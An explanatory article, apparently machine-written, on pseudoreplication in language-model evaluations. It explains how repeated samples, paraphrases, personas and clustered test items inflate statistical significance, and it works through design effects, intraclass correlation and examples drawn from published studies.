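# False statistical significance from extra data points generated by one AI model

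## What counts as a data point when a model is tested

Researchers test language models much as psychologists test people, by posing questions, scoring the answers and using statistics to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. But a model, unlike a person, can answer the same question a thousand times at little cost and with no memory of its earlier answers. If researchers count each of those answers as a separate piece of evidence, differences due to chance can appear statistically significant. Biologists, who encountered this error long before language models existed, call it pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one thing as if they were measurements of several things.

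Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model refuses fewer requests when the user claims to be a security professional. The researcher writes eight scenarios, each in one version with the claim and one without, and collects 500 answers to each version, or 8,000 in all. The model refuses 50% of the requests without the claim and 45% of those with it. A standard test on the 8,000 answers gives a p-value of about 0.000007, which looks like very strong evidence that the claim reduces refusals.

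The evidence looks much weaker scenario by scenario. Refusals fell by 30 percentage points in one scenario, 20 in another and 5 in a third. They did not change in two, and rose by 2, 3 and 10 points in the other three. The average is still a fall of 5 points, but a test on the eight changes gives a p-value of about 0.32, which is almost no evidence of an effect. Both calculations use the same answers, but the first treats them as 8,000 data points and the second as eight.

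### The vocabulary of a test

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect (here, that the claim makes no difference to refusals). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. When the p-value falls below a threshold, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant. The usual threshold is 0.05, though Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) say in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the number has no deeper meaning and that they use it because many papers do. A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. The false-positive rate is how often this happens when the null hypothesis is true, which is 5% for a correctly calculated test with a threshold of 0.05.

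The effect size is how big the difference is, in this case 5 percentage points. It is separate from the p-value, since with enough data even a trivial difference will have a tiny p-value.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, due to chance in sampling. For a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

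SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the observed proportion and n the number of independent observations. With half the answers refusals and n = 40, the standard error is about 8 points; with n = 4,000 it is 0.8. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, and intervals built this way should contain the true value 95% of the time. Counting every answer, the researcher's interval for the fall in refusals runs from about 3 to 7 points. Counting scenarios, it runs from a rise of 6 points to a fall of 16. (With only eight values, the multiplier goes up from 1.96 to 2.36.)

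The result of a significance test therefore depends on n, which must count only independent observations. Two observations are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other once you know the overall average. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates this with height. Measuring ten unrelated people gives ten pieces of information about the average height in a population, while measuring one person ten times gives only one.

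Repeated answers to the same prompt look much like ten measurements of one person. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small models and had a judge model label each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At the study's most random setting, with five answers per request, each model got the same label all five times on between 76% and 87% of requests. Frequent refusal alone cannot explain this consistency. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, refused about 79% of the time across all settings, so its answers to five unrelated requests would all be refusals only about 31% of the time. Its five answers to the same request got the same label 76% of the time.

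### How one model yields thousands of data points

Here, an item is one scenario, question or task, whatever its wording. A variant is a reworded, translated or template-filled version of an item, and a sample is one answer to one prompt. A cluster is a group of observations that tend to resemble one another because they share a source. Researchers can add data points from the same cluster in at least seven ways.

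| Way of adding data points | What is new each time | What the data points share |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again in a fresh conversation, at a non-zero temperature (the setting that governs how random the answers are) | The random choices made during the answer | The item, its wording, the model and its settings |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | The wording | The item, the model and often the habits of whoever wrote the paraphrases |
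| Filling a template with other names or numbers | A few words | The sentence around the gap, the task and the model |
| Translating the prompt | The language | The content of the item, most of its difficulty and the model |
| Assigning personas ("answer as a retired teacher") | The description of the respondent | The question, and one model's picture of all such people |
| Counting several turns, or several tokens (word fragments), of one answer | The position in the text | The item, the model and all the text that came before |
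| Scoring an answer again with a judge model | The judge's random choices | The answer, and any standing bias of the judge |

When a model is asked the same question again, only chance can change its answer. How much information a repeat adds depends on the item and the measure. In Larsen's data, 89% of the requests that involved copyright had unstable labels, so repeating them was informative. None of the requests about self-harm had unstable labels. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes about 11% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to differences between repeat answers, compared with 34% of the variance in fluency, the number of ideas they produced.

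Paraphrasing a prompt can reveal whether a model's answer depends on incidental details of wording, which repeating the prompt cannot. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes models that seemed to have human-like moral preferences, many of which reversed when other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". But ten wordings of one dilemma still test only that dilemma. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies how training a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave broadly. Its main comparisons use 50 answers to each of eight standard questions. The analysis takes the cluster of answers to a prompt as its unit, because treating the answers as independent "would inflate every sample size".

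Test items made from a template or by translation are less independent than they look. If the fixed wording of a template makes the model treat a prompt as suspicious, it affects all 200 copies that differ only in the name. MGSM, a test of school mathematics in many languages, has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of only 250 problems. When Miller accounted for that grouping in real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

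Of the seven, personas are the most tempting to count as separate data points, because each answer comes with a name, an age and an occupation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) explains that social scientists call the resulting datasets "silicon samples" and intend them to stand in for human respondents. Lin reviews a finding that bears on whether the members of such a sample are statistically independent. A crowd's average guess is often good because individual errors are independent and cancel out. Simulated crowds did not show this effect, because the agents drew on one body of knowledge and their errors were not independent.

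Asking a model all the questions in one long conversation creates another link between its answers, because each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares forty prompts in one session, which yield forty observations clustered within that session, to one participant reading forty sentences.

Scoring the same answers repeatedly with one judge model can reduce random error, but it cannot correct the judge's bias. Larsen had two different judge models label the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Over twenty answers per request, 32% of requests changed label at least once according to one judge, and 27% according to the other. Running either judge ten more times would not have revealed this gap. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing,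 2026) shows the effect on 95% intervals using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. If the calculation ignores the choice of judge and the wording of the judge's instructions, the intervals contain the true value less often as the data grow, because they narrow around the wrong number.

Even testing more models does not increase the number of test items. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), in which three models reviewed the same proposed code changes, warns that pooling their results would triple the apparent sample size while adding far less information, because a change that is hard to review is hard for all three.

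### Independent for one purpose only

Two answers drawn in separate conversations cannot influence each other, because the model carries nothing over from one to the next and its random choices are new each time. One could reasonably object that this makes the answers independent.

Repeated answers from one model are independent of one another so long as the prompt and the model stay fixed. Suppose a bag holds bent coins, each with its own bias, and one coin is taken out and tossed a thousand times. The tosses are independent and measure that coin's bias very precisely, but they provide almost no information about the average bias of the coins in the bag, because only one coin was sampled. Lin makes the same distinction for language models: repeated answers in fresh contexts may be "conditionally independent draws" from what the model would say to that prompt, but they are not independent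 in the way that answers from different people are.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the point as a sum:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance is how much a model's score varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Data variance is how much the model's average score varies from question to question. Averaging more answers per question shrinks the effect of prediction variance towards zero but doesn't change the effect of data variance.

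In Wang's example, there is no prediction variance because each model always gives the same answer to a given question. On 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Running the test a million more times would give the same gap every time. But a different set of 100 questions would typically move a score like A's by about 5 points, so a gap of 2 is no reason to think B is the better model.

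Repeated answers are still useful. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise usually accounts for most of the noise in the difference between their scores, so averaging several answers per question can make the comparison much more precise. Prediction noise is also the only kind that matters when the listed questions are all that anyone cares about, as in a driving test with a published question list.

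The researcher with eight scenarios could therefore defend the tiny p-value as a statement about how that model responds to those eight scenarios as worded. But it is too small by several orders of magnitude as evidence about how the model treats security professionals in general. For that broader claim, the independent unit is the scenario, so an observation counts as new evidence only if it comes from a newly drawn scenario.

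### Pseudoreplication in ecology and neuroscience

The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, explained the error with an example. An ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves on the bottom of a lake rot at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres, and puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags can show a difference between the two spots but not between the two depths, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert checked 176 published experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

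The principle was old. Hurlbert recalled in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (1993) that one reviewer of the manuscript had objected that "there is nothing new here". In an interview with Sridhar, *Revisiting Hurlbert 1984* (2020), he said that agricultural journals would never have accepted a fertiliser trial with one treated field and one untreated field. He credited the paper's influence partly to the label, which let people point out the error without writing paragraphs about it. The label has now reached AI research. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Hurlbert in arguing that researchers should analyse results item by item.

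Lazic brought the term "pseudoreplication" to neuroscience in 2010. In Lazic's example, a researcher takes ten measurements from each of two rats, drawn from a population whose true average is 50. Treating the twenty measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027 and a 95% interval from 32.9 to 40.2, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the average is not 50. Averaging within each rat first gives a p-value of 0.287 and an interval from −46 to 119, which is appropriately wide because two rats reveal very little about a population. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, Lazic found pseudoreplication in 12% of papers and suspected it in another 36%. In *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (2018), Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò surveyed animal studies of a design for which regulators give clear guidance on replication. They found genuine replication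 in 22% and pseudoreplication in 46%, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

*Better statistical reporting does not lead to statistical rigour* (Eleftheriou, Giachetti and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of whether the warnings worked. It covers 345 studies of mice with fragile X syndrome, an inherited developmental condition, and 300 studies of mice with other neurological disorders from five leading journals, all published between 2001 and 2024. Two people scored each paper independently. If a paper gave too little detail and showed no obvious sign of the error, they gave it the benefit of the doubt.

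In both groups, most papers had at least one figure that appeared to rest on pseudoreplication. The share was higher in 2013–2024 than in 2001–2012, by 14 percentage points for fragile X (95% interval 1 to 28) and by 17 points for the other disorders (4 to 30). Over the same period, the share of papers with adequate statistical detail rose by more than 50 points in each group. This fuller reporting, rather than a decline in standards, probably explains the rise in errors. Peter Kind, who co-led the audit, told The Transmitter in *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication* that it had made the error easier to spot. But among the later fragile X papers, those with adequate detail were as likely to contain the error as those without, so researchers were stating their sample sizes clearly and still counting the wrong thing.

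The audit covers only studies whose design allowed the error, and it counted a paper as affected if even one figure contained it, so it does not show that most mouse research is false. Eleftheriou and colleagues put the true false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 33% when it compares two groups of three mice, with six cells from each mouse and as much variation between mice as within them. The distortion grows sharply beyond about ten measurements per animal, and a researcher who draws 500 answers per scenario far exceeds that number.

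Still, a pseudoreplicated result can turn out to be right. *Statistical errors may taint as many as half of mouse studies* (Gholipour, 2018) describes the paper that first alarmed Kind, in which researchers measured 10 neurons in each of 16 mice and treated them as 160 data points. The paper's lead scientist gave Kind the data. Kind reanalysed them by animal, and the effect was still significant.

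## Choosing the claim and the unit that must be repeated

Whether a sample is large or small depends on the claim, so anyone who tests a model has to decide what the conclusion will be about before counting the data.

Claims about language models differ in how far they extend beyond what was studied. The broader the claim, the more kinds of unit the researcher must sample anew. Asking what a second team could change and still expect the same result helps the researcher choose the right breadth.

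| The claim is about | Independent unit | What a second team could change |
|---|---|---|
| This model on these exact prompts | Sample | Only the random choices made during the answer |
| This model on this kind of situation | Item | The scenarios |
| This model on this kind of situation, whatever the wording | Item and variant | The scenarios and the phrasing |
| This training method | Trained model | The training run, and so the model itself |
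| Language models in general | Model of separate origin | The developer, the training data and the design |

A claim that a training method works across some kind of situation needs both several trained models and several scenarios, because training another model or choosing other scenarios could have changed the result.

### One dataset, several sample sizes

Suppose a company trains a model with a new method meant to stop it from flattering users. A tester writes 20 scenarios in which a user shows the model flawed work. The tester words each scenario in the same five ways (blunt, polite, anxious and so on) and collects ten answers to each of the 100 prompts. Of the 1,000 answers, 40% praise the flawed work.

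That is ample for measuring this model on these 100 prompts. The standard error is at most 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 43%.

For a claim about flawed work in general, the tester has 20 observations, one average per scenario. If those averages have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 25/√20, or 5.6 points, and the interval runs from 28% to 52%. Collecting 100 answers per prompt instead of ten would barely narrow the interval.

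The wording adds further uncertainty. Suppose the five phrasings produced praise in 25%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 55% of answers. This variation alone contributes a standard error of about 5 points, which brings the total to a little over 7 for a claim that covers new scenarios and new phrasings. The tester could have avoided most of this added uncertainty, without collecting more answers, by writing five different phrasings for each scenario. The test would then have used 100 phrasings instead of five, so each one would have affected the result much less.

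For a claim about the training method, the 1,000 answers are a single observation. They show that one model trained this way praised flawed work 40% of the time. Repeating the training from another training seed (the random starting point of a run) would produce a different model with its own rate. The tester cannot tell from one model how far that rate would be from 40%, and so cannot calculate a standard error for the method's average rate.

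Some conclusions need only one model, even if they seem high on the ladder. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (Milička, 2024) distinguishes claims that some model can do something from claims that no model can. One clear case proves the first kind and refutes the second. If the company had announced that its method makes flattery impossible, a single well-documented flattering answer would refute it without a significance test.

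Claims about language models in general are the hardest to support. Testing more models helps less than one might expect, because models learn from much of the same web text, as Milička points out, and newer ones often learn from text that older ones wrote. Ten models may therefore share a habit because they have a common source. Ten versions from one developer also don't count as ten models of separate origin.

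### Units of observation, experiment and analysis

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* defines three units. The unit of observation is one answer to one item in one session. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher independently sampled or manipulated. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. A researcher who runs each model 20 times and averages the runs into one score per model has 20 observations of each model, but the unit of analysis is the model.

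The experimental unit depends on the study's design. If the study compares many models, the unit is the model. If it varies the prompts given to one model, the unit is the prompt condition. If it repeats a questionnaire to see how stable the scores are, the unit is the session.

Twenty sessions with the same questionnaire count as twenty units for a claim about the model's score on that questionnaire, but they don't show how the model would answer other questions on the same subject.

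When a study has fewer than about five models, the workflow advises treating any model-level result as a description of those models only. A researcher can still compare two models. The claim "Model A writes better code than model B" is about two named models, so testing it requires many coding tasks but no additional models. Testing "Models with published weights write worse code than models without" requires many models of each kind, because the claim is about two classes of model.

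In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin argues that neither of psychologists' two standard ways of treating a respondent fits a language model. The first treats the model as one participant and averages its repeated answers to estimate a stable trait. But the estimate may reflect the prompt as much as the model. Lin cites research in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality inventory held steady over about four months, but prompts that assigned it a character could shift them.

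The second way is to treat the model as a population and each answer as a new member of it, although one model's answers aren't independent in the way different people's are. Lin's example of the resulting error is a study that counts 1,000 answers generated at a temperature of 1.0 as 1,000 participants. Lin concludes that researchers have to justify their statistical assumptions for each study instead of borrowing them from research on people. Researchers can't determine how many participants a language model study has until they have written down the claim.

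### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language had the same problem. They usually tested many people on a short list of words, then drew conclusions about the whole language. E. B. Coleman objected to this in 1964, and Herbert Clark made the objection famous in 1973, calling the error the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose people are, on average, equally good with nouns and verbs at some task, such as spelling. One experimenter, who believes nouns are easier, tests a group of people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs. The chosen nouns happen to be easy, so people do better on them, and the difference is statistically significant. A second experimenter, who believes verbs are easier, uses another random list and finds a statistically significant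 advantage for verbs. Both have good evidence about the words on their own lists, but they are wrong to conclude that nouns or verbs are easier in English as a whole.

More participants would not have helped. Suppose, for illustration, that the difficulty of individual words varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each experimenter uses 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The average difficulty of the two sets will then typically differ by 10 × √(2/20), or about 3 points, by chance alone. Adding participants reduces the error due to participants but not this difference between the lists, so with enough participants almost any pair of lists will give a significant difference in one direction or the other.

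In statistics, a factor is fixed when the claim is only about the values in the study, and random when those values stand for a larger set. The fallacy is to treat a random factor as fixed. Ball and colleagues also use an informal definition, in which a factor is fixed if the particular choice makes no difference to the claim, like the colour of the experimenter's socks. Deciding that a factor makes no difference takes judgement, which can be wrong.

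The error can be large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no true effect and counted how often the usual tests, which allowed for variation among people or among words but not both, produced a false positive. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate. Tests that allowed for both kinds of variation were very conservative when words differed little, so they were likely to miss real effects.

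In a test of a language model, extra samples correspond to extra participants, and the items correspond to the words. Adding samples is more tempting than adding participants because samples cost much less.

### GPT-4 and the mangoes

Ball and colleagues examined whether this fallacy affected published claims about what models can do. They tested GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that later models have far surpassed. Their results are therefore out of date as a measure of ability, but they still demonstrate the statistical problem well.

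In the counting task, a program made a list by randomly repeating two words, such as "mango" and "peach", and GPT-4 had to count how many times the first of the two words appeared. Each condition used 500 new lists. The researchers then made changes that would hardly matter to a person. They put the list before the question instead of after it, replaced the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", or made "mango" fill about 70% of the list instead of 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

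| Words in the list | Original | List before question | Other words | 70% mango |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 88.6 | 53.6 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 17.6 |

The usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of 2.7 points for the 89.0% in the top row. Moving the list changed the score by 7.6 points at the list length in that row and by more than 27 points at lengths of 15, 20 and 30. A chi-squared test, which compares counts of right and wrong answers, gave p-values below 0.001 for that change at every length. The effects also didn't follow a simple rule, since a higher share of mangoes made GPT-4 less accurate on lists of up to 20 words and more accurate on longer ones.

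Multiplication gave a similar result. GPT-4 got 80.0% of problems right when the four-digit number came before the two-digit number, and 69% when the order was reversed (p = 0.0001). With five-digit and two-digit numbers, the scores were 48.4% and 40.6%. Order made no significant difference in the other three pairs compared.

Someone who had run only the original counting prompt could have reported that GPT-4 counts ten-word lists correctly 89% of the time, give or take 3 points. That statement is sound for random mango-and-peach lists with that wording, but the margin is far too small for a claim about counting in general. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual formula gives only a lower bound on the margin of error once wording and content can vary.

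They could not say how large the true margin is. Two wordings are enough to prove that wording matters, but far too few to estimate how much scores vary across all reasonable wordings. They also chose tasks that they expected to be hard for this kind of model, and they did not prompt it to reason step by step, so sensitivity elsewhere may be smaller. (The paper gives the temperature as 0.7 in one sentence and 0.9 in another, which leaves even the narrowest claim slightly underspecified.)

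### Is a benchmark a sample or the whole target?

An advantage of the random lists is that the program drew them at random from a known population, the 1,048,576 possible mango-and-peach lists of 20 words. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, have no such population. People wrote the questions, threw some out and published the rest. Researchers disagree about whether to analyse these questions as a random sample anyway.

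Miller argues that researchers should treat the questions as a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, because this lets them study the skill behind the score. The paper that introduces the software library *evalci* (2026) builds this idea into its definition of an evaluation, whose result it calls a noisy estimate of a population quantity. The practical case for this view is strong, because people choosing a model almost always want to know how it will do on their own questions rather than on a particular 500 that are already public.

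The opposing view is that a fixed benchmark can contain every question of interest, as with a driving test whose questions are published or a company's list of 200 requests that its product must refuse. A sceptic can add that the super-population is a fiction in most other cases too, because nobody can describe it except as "questions like these".

The choice changes the error bars a great deal. Let n be the number of questions, K the number of answers to each, B the data variance (between questions) and W the prediction variance (among answers to one question). Then the standard error of the average score is

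if the questions are a sample: SE = √( (B + W/K) / n )

if the questions are the whole target: SE = √( W / (K × n) )

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so that B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. With 100 questions and ten answers to each, the standard error is 3.2 points if the questions are treated as a sample and 1.3 points if they are treated as a fixed target. With 1,000 answers to each, the two standard errors are 2.9 and 0.13 points.

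The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepts both targets and asks evaluators to say which one they mean. In February 2026, NIST announced a statistical guide in *New Report*, which calls performance on the listed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST compared methods using results from 22 models on three benchmarks. Two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, a common shortcut, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who uses the wrong target can therefore miss a real difference as well as report a false one.

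This settles most of the dispute, since the two sides are largely answering different questions. On the remaining point, an interval does mean something when the population is imaginary, but less than it seems to. It shows how much the score would move if someone replaced the test questions with others of the same sort, written and filtered in the same way. It leaves out the difference between those questions and the ones users will ask, so for a claim about a skill, it is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

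### Replies to Clark, and a rule from economics

Psychologists had much of this argument after Clark's paper. One reply was that good design can deal with differences between items, making a separate analysis by items unnecessary. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, point to matching and counterbalancing. Matching means choosing, for example, nouns and verbs that are alike in properties such as length and frequency. Counterbalancing means using every item equally often in every condition, so that an easy item helps all conditions equally.

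Counterbalancing is easy in tests of language models, because a model can answer both versions of a scenario without remembering the first. It removes differences in how hard the items are, but not differences in how strongly the treatment affects them. The earlier test with eight security scenarios was counterbalanced, since each scenario appeared in both versions. The effect still ranged from a fall of 30 points to a rise of 10 across scenarios, and another eight scenarios could easily have given a different average.

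Economists face a similar choice about when to cluster standard errors, which means allowing for correlation between observations in the same group. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) bases the choice on how the data came about. Researchers should cluster if they sampled whole groups from a larger set of groups, or if they assigned the treatment to whole groups. Otherwise they should not cluster, even if doing so would change the result. The paper therefore rejects two common practices, clustering whenever the data look correlated and clustering at the highest level available, which many economists follow on the theory that caution does no harm.

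A simulation in the paper shows why the data alone are not enough to choose between clustered and ordinary standard errors. The population had 100 groups. The treatment raised the outcome in half of them and lowered it by the same amount in the rest, so its average effect was zero. The simulation sampled individuals at random from the whole population and assigned the treatment to each at random. Clustered standard errors were more than ten times as large as ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones were correct because the sample included every group in the population. If the same 100 groups had been a small sample from thousands, the same data would have required clustered standard errors.

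When applied to language models, the sampling part of the rule leads to the same distinction between the two targets. Repeated answers need to be clustered by question if the questions represent a larger set, but not if the claim is only about those questions.

People debating benchmarks tend to overlook that the unit depends on how the treatment is assigned. Suppose a tester includes a claim to be a security professional in four scenarios and leaves it out of four others. The tester has assigned the treatment by scenario, so the scenario is the unit even if nobody cares about any scenario beyond those eight. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty between the two sets would look like an effect of the claim. Similarly, a company applies a training method to a whole model at once, so every answer from that model has received the same treatment. The model is therefore the unit, however many questions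 the tester asks.

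## How extra samples inflate false positives and effect sizes

The claim being tested determines the independent unit. If a test counts every answer as independent instead, the size of its error depends largely on how many samples each cluster contains and how similar the samples within a cluster are.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The usual measure of that resemblance is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that lies between clusters rather than within them. If B is the variance between scenarios and W is the variance among repeated answers to one scenario, then

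ICC = B / (B + W)

The ICC is 1 if a model always answers a given scenario in the same way but answers differ between scenarios. A second answer to the same scenario then adds no information. If every scenario has the same refusal rate, the ICC is 0 and a repeated answer is as informative as an answer to a new scenario. In Miller's example, where B was 1/12 and W was 1/6, the ICC was one third.

Suppose a researcher collects m samples from each of c scenarios. As in the earlier formula for a sample of questions, the average over all the scenarios has a variance of (B + W/m) / c. If all c × m answers were independent, the variance would be (B + W) / (c × m). Dividing the real variance by this one gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate:

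design effect = (mB + W) / (B + W) = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The formula comes from survey sampling, and *GYROval* credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would provide the same precision.

Even a small ICC can substantially reduce the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers safety tests whose prompts come in families built from the same template. With an ICC of 0.1, families of 10 prompts have a design effect of 1.9. Families of 25 have a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is only about 29% of the number of prompts.

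As m grows, the effective sample size approaches c / ICC but never exceeds it. With 50 scenarios and an ICC of 0.3, it stays below 167 however many samples are drawn. If the 1,000 "participants" in Lin's example were all answers to one prompt, and the ICC were 0.3, they would be equivalent to about three independent observations of how the model responds to prompts of that kind.

### A worked example with different scenarios in each condition

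Suppose a researcher compares refusal rates in two conditions. Each condition has its own 25 scenarios, with 20 samples per scenario, for 500 answers per condition and 1,000 in all. The ICC is 0.3. The model refuses half the requests on average, and there is no true difference between the conditions.

A naive test treats every answer as independent. It uses the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and estimates the standard error of the difference as √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or 3.2 percentage points. Any difference larger than 1.96 × 3.2 = 6.2 points therefore counts as significant.

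The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 149. The real standard error is √6.7 times the naive one, or 8.2 points. The threshold of 6.2 points is thus only 0.76 real standard errors from zero. About 45% of a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies further than that from its centre, so the naive test gives a false positive about 45% of the time instead of 5%. In general,

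false-positive rate = 2 × [1 − Φ(1.96 / √design effect)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The table applies this formula to the same 50 scenarios.

| Samples per scenario | Total answers | Design effect | Effective sample size | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 5% |
| 5 | 250 | 2.2 | 114 | 19% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 6.7 | 149 | 45% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 30.7 | 163 | 72% |
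| 1,000 | 50,000 | 300.7 | 166 | 91% |

The false positive rate climbs towards 100% because two sets of 25 scenarios are never exactly alike. Even with unlimited samples, their average refusal rates would typically differ by about 7.7 points by chance. But the difference needed for significance in the naive test shrinks as samples are added, to under 1 point at 1,000 samples per scenario. A stricter threshold helps little, since with 100 samples per scenario the naive test would still give a p-value below 0.001 about 55% of the time.

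These figures are based on the assumption that chance differences between the two averages approximately follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. That is usually reasonable with 25 scenarios per condition, but less so if a few scenarios produce nearly all the refusals.

An ICC of 0.3 is not unusually high for tests of this kind. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents on two benchmarks, in most cases 64 times per question. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and the use of tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high ICC desirable because it suggests that the agent behaves consistently, but the agent's repeated answers are then more redundant as data points.

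The same paper makes this error. Its formula for confidence intervals divides by the total number of trials, as if all of them were independent, even though another of its formulas correctly splits the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6%, with an ICC of 0.304. The confidence-interval formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points for that score. Allowing for the design effect raises it to 2.7 points, if we treat the 26 questions as a sample from a larger set.

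Careless calculation tends to make an ICC estimate too high. Scenario averages differ partly by chance, so the researcher has to subtract W/m from their variance to get B. Without that step, five samples per scenario would turn a true ICC of 0.3 into about 0.39. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which measures how much agents' scores vary from run to run, makes this correction. It also calculates the ICC separately for each task, because pooling the raw scores would mix differences between tasks with the differences of interest.

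The effective sample size is an approximation based on variance, and it works poorly for rare events. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and a tester tries 520 prompts in families of 10 with an ICC of 0.1. If the prompts were independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers would be 0.5%. Replacing 520 with the effective sample size of 274 raises this chance to 6.4%. A beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own harm rate, puts it at 2.6%. The effective sample size therefore overcorrects for the clustering, and Kaur recommends modelling the clustering directly for rare events.

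Readers often cannot make either calculation from what a company publishes. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model that gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic collected five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts affected. The share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, is therefore unknown, and so is the ICC.

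### The AMEL study: 8,387 observations worth about 870

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) did this calculation for a large experiment on whether a model's earlier answers in a conversation sway its later ones. Twelve models made yes-or-no judgements about 63 items, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a meal was healthy. They judged each item in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 exchanges whose answers were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split.

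After removing duplicates, Temkit had 84,088 answers. Each combination of model, item and type of history had ten repeats, which Temkit averaged and compared with the same model's average for that item in a fresh conversation. This produced 8,387 scores, each measuring a shift in the model's judgement. The average shift was about 5 percentage points, and a test that treated the scores as independent gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵³. (The paper's definition of the score conflicts with its account of the direction of the shift, but this does not affect the sample-size calculation.)

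Averaging the repeats removed one layer of clustering, but about 133 scores still came from each item. The intraclass correlation for items was 0.066, so the design effect was 1 + 132 × 0.066, or 9.7. Temkit estimates the effective sample size at about 870.

That figure leaves out clustering by model. Temkit used the ICC for items because it was larger than the ICC for models, which was 0.026. But the design effect also depends on the size of the clusters, and with only 12 models, each contributed about 700 scores. The design effect for models alone is therefore about 1 + 698 × 0.026, or 19, twice the one for items. To allow for both, one can divide each source's share of the variance by its number of units and add the results:

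effective sample size ≈ 1 / (0.066/63 + 0.026/12 + 0.908/8,387) ≈ 300

If the claim is only about these twelve models, 870 is the better figure and Temkit was right to leave out clustering by model. For language models in general, 300 is closer, but still too high because several of the models come from the same developers. A simple test on the twelve models' average scores, which the paper lists, gives a p-value of about 0.003. That is still good evidence of a shift on these 63 items, but much weaker evidence than a p-value of 10⁻⁵³.

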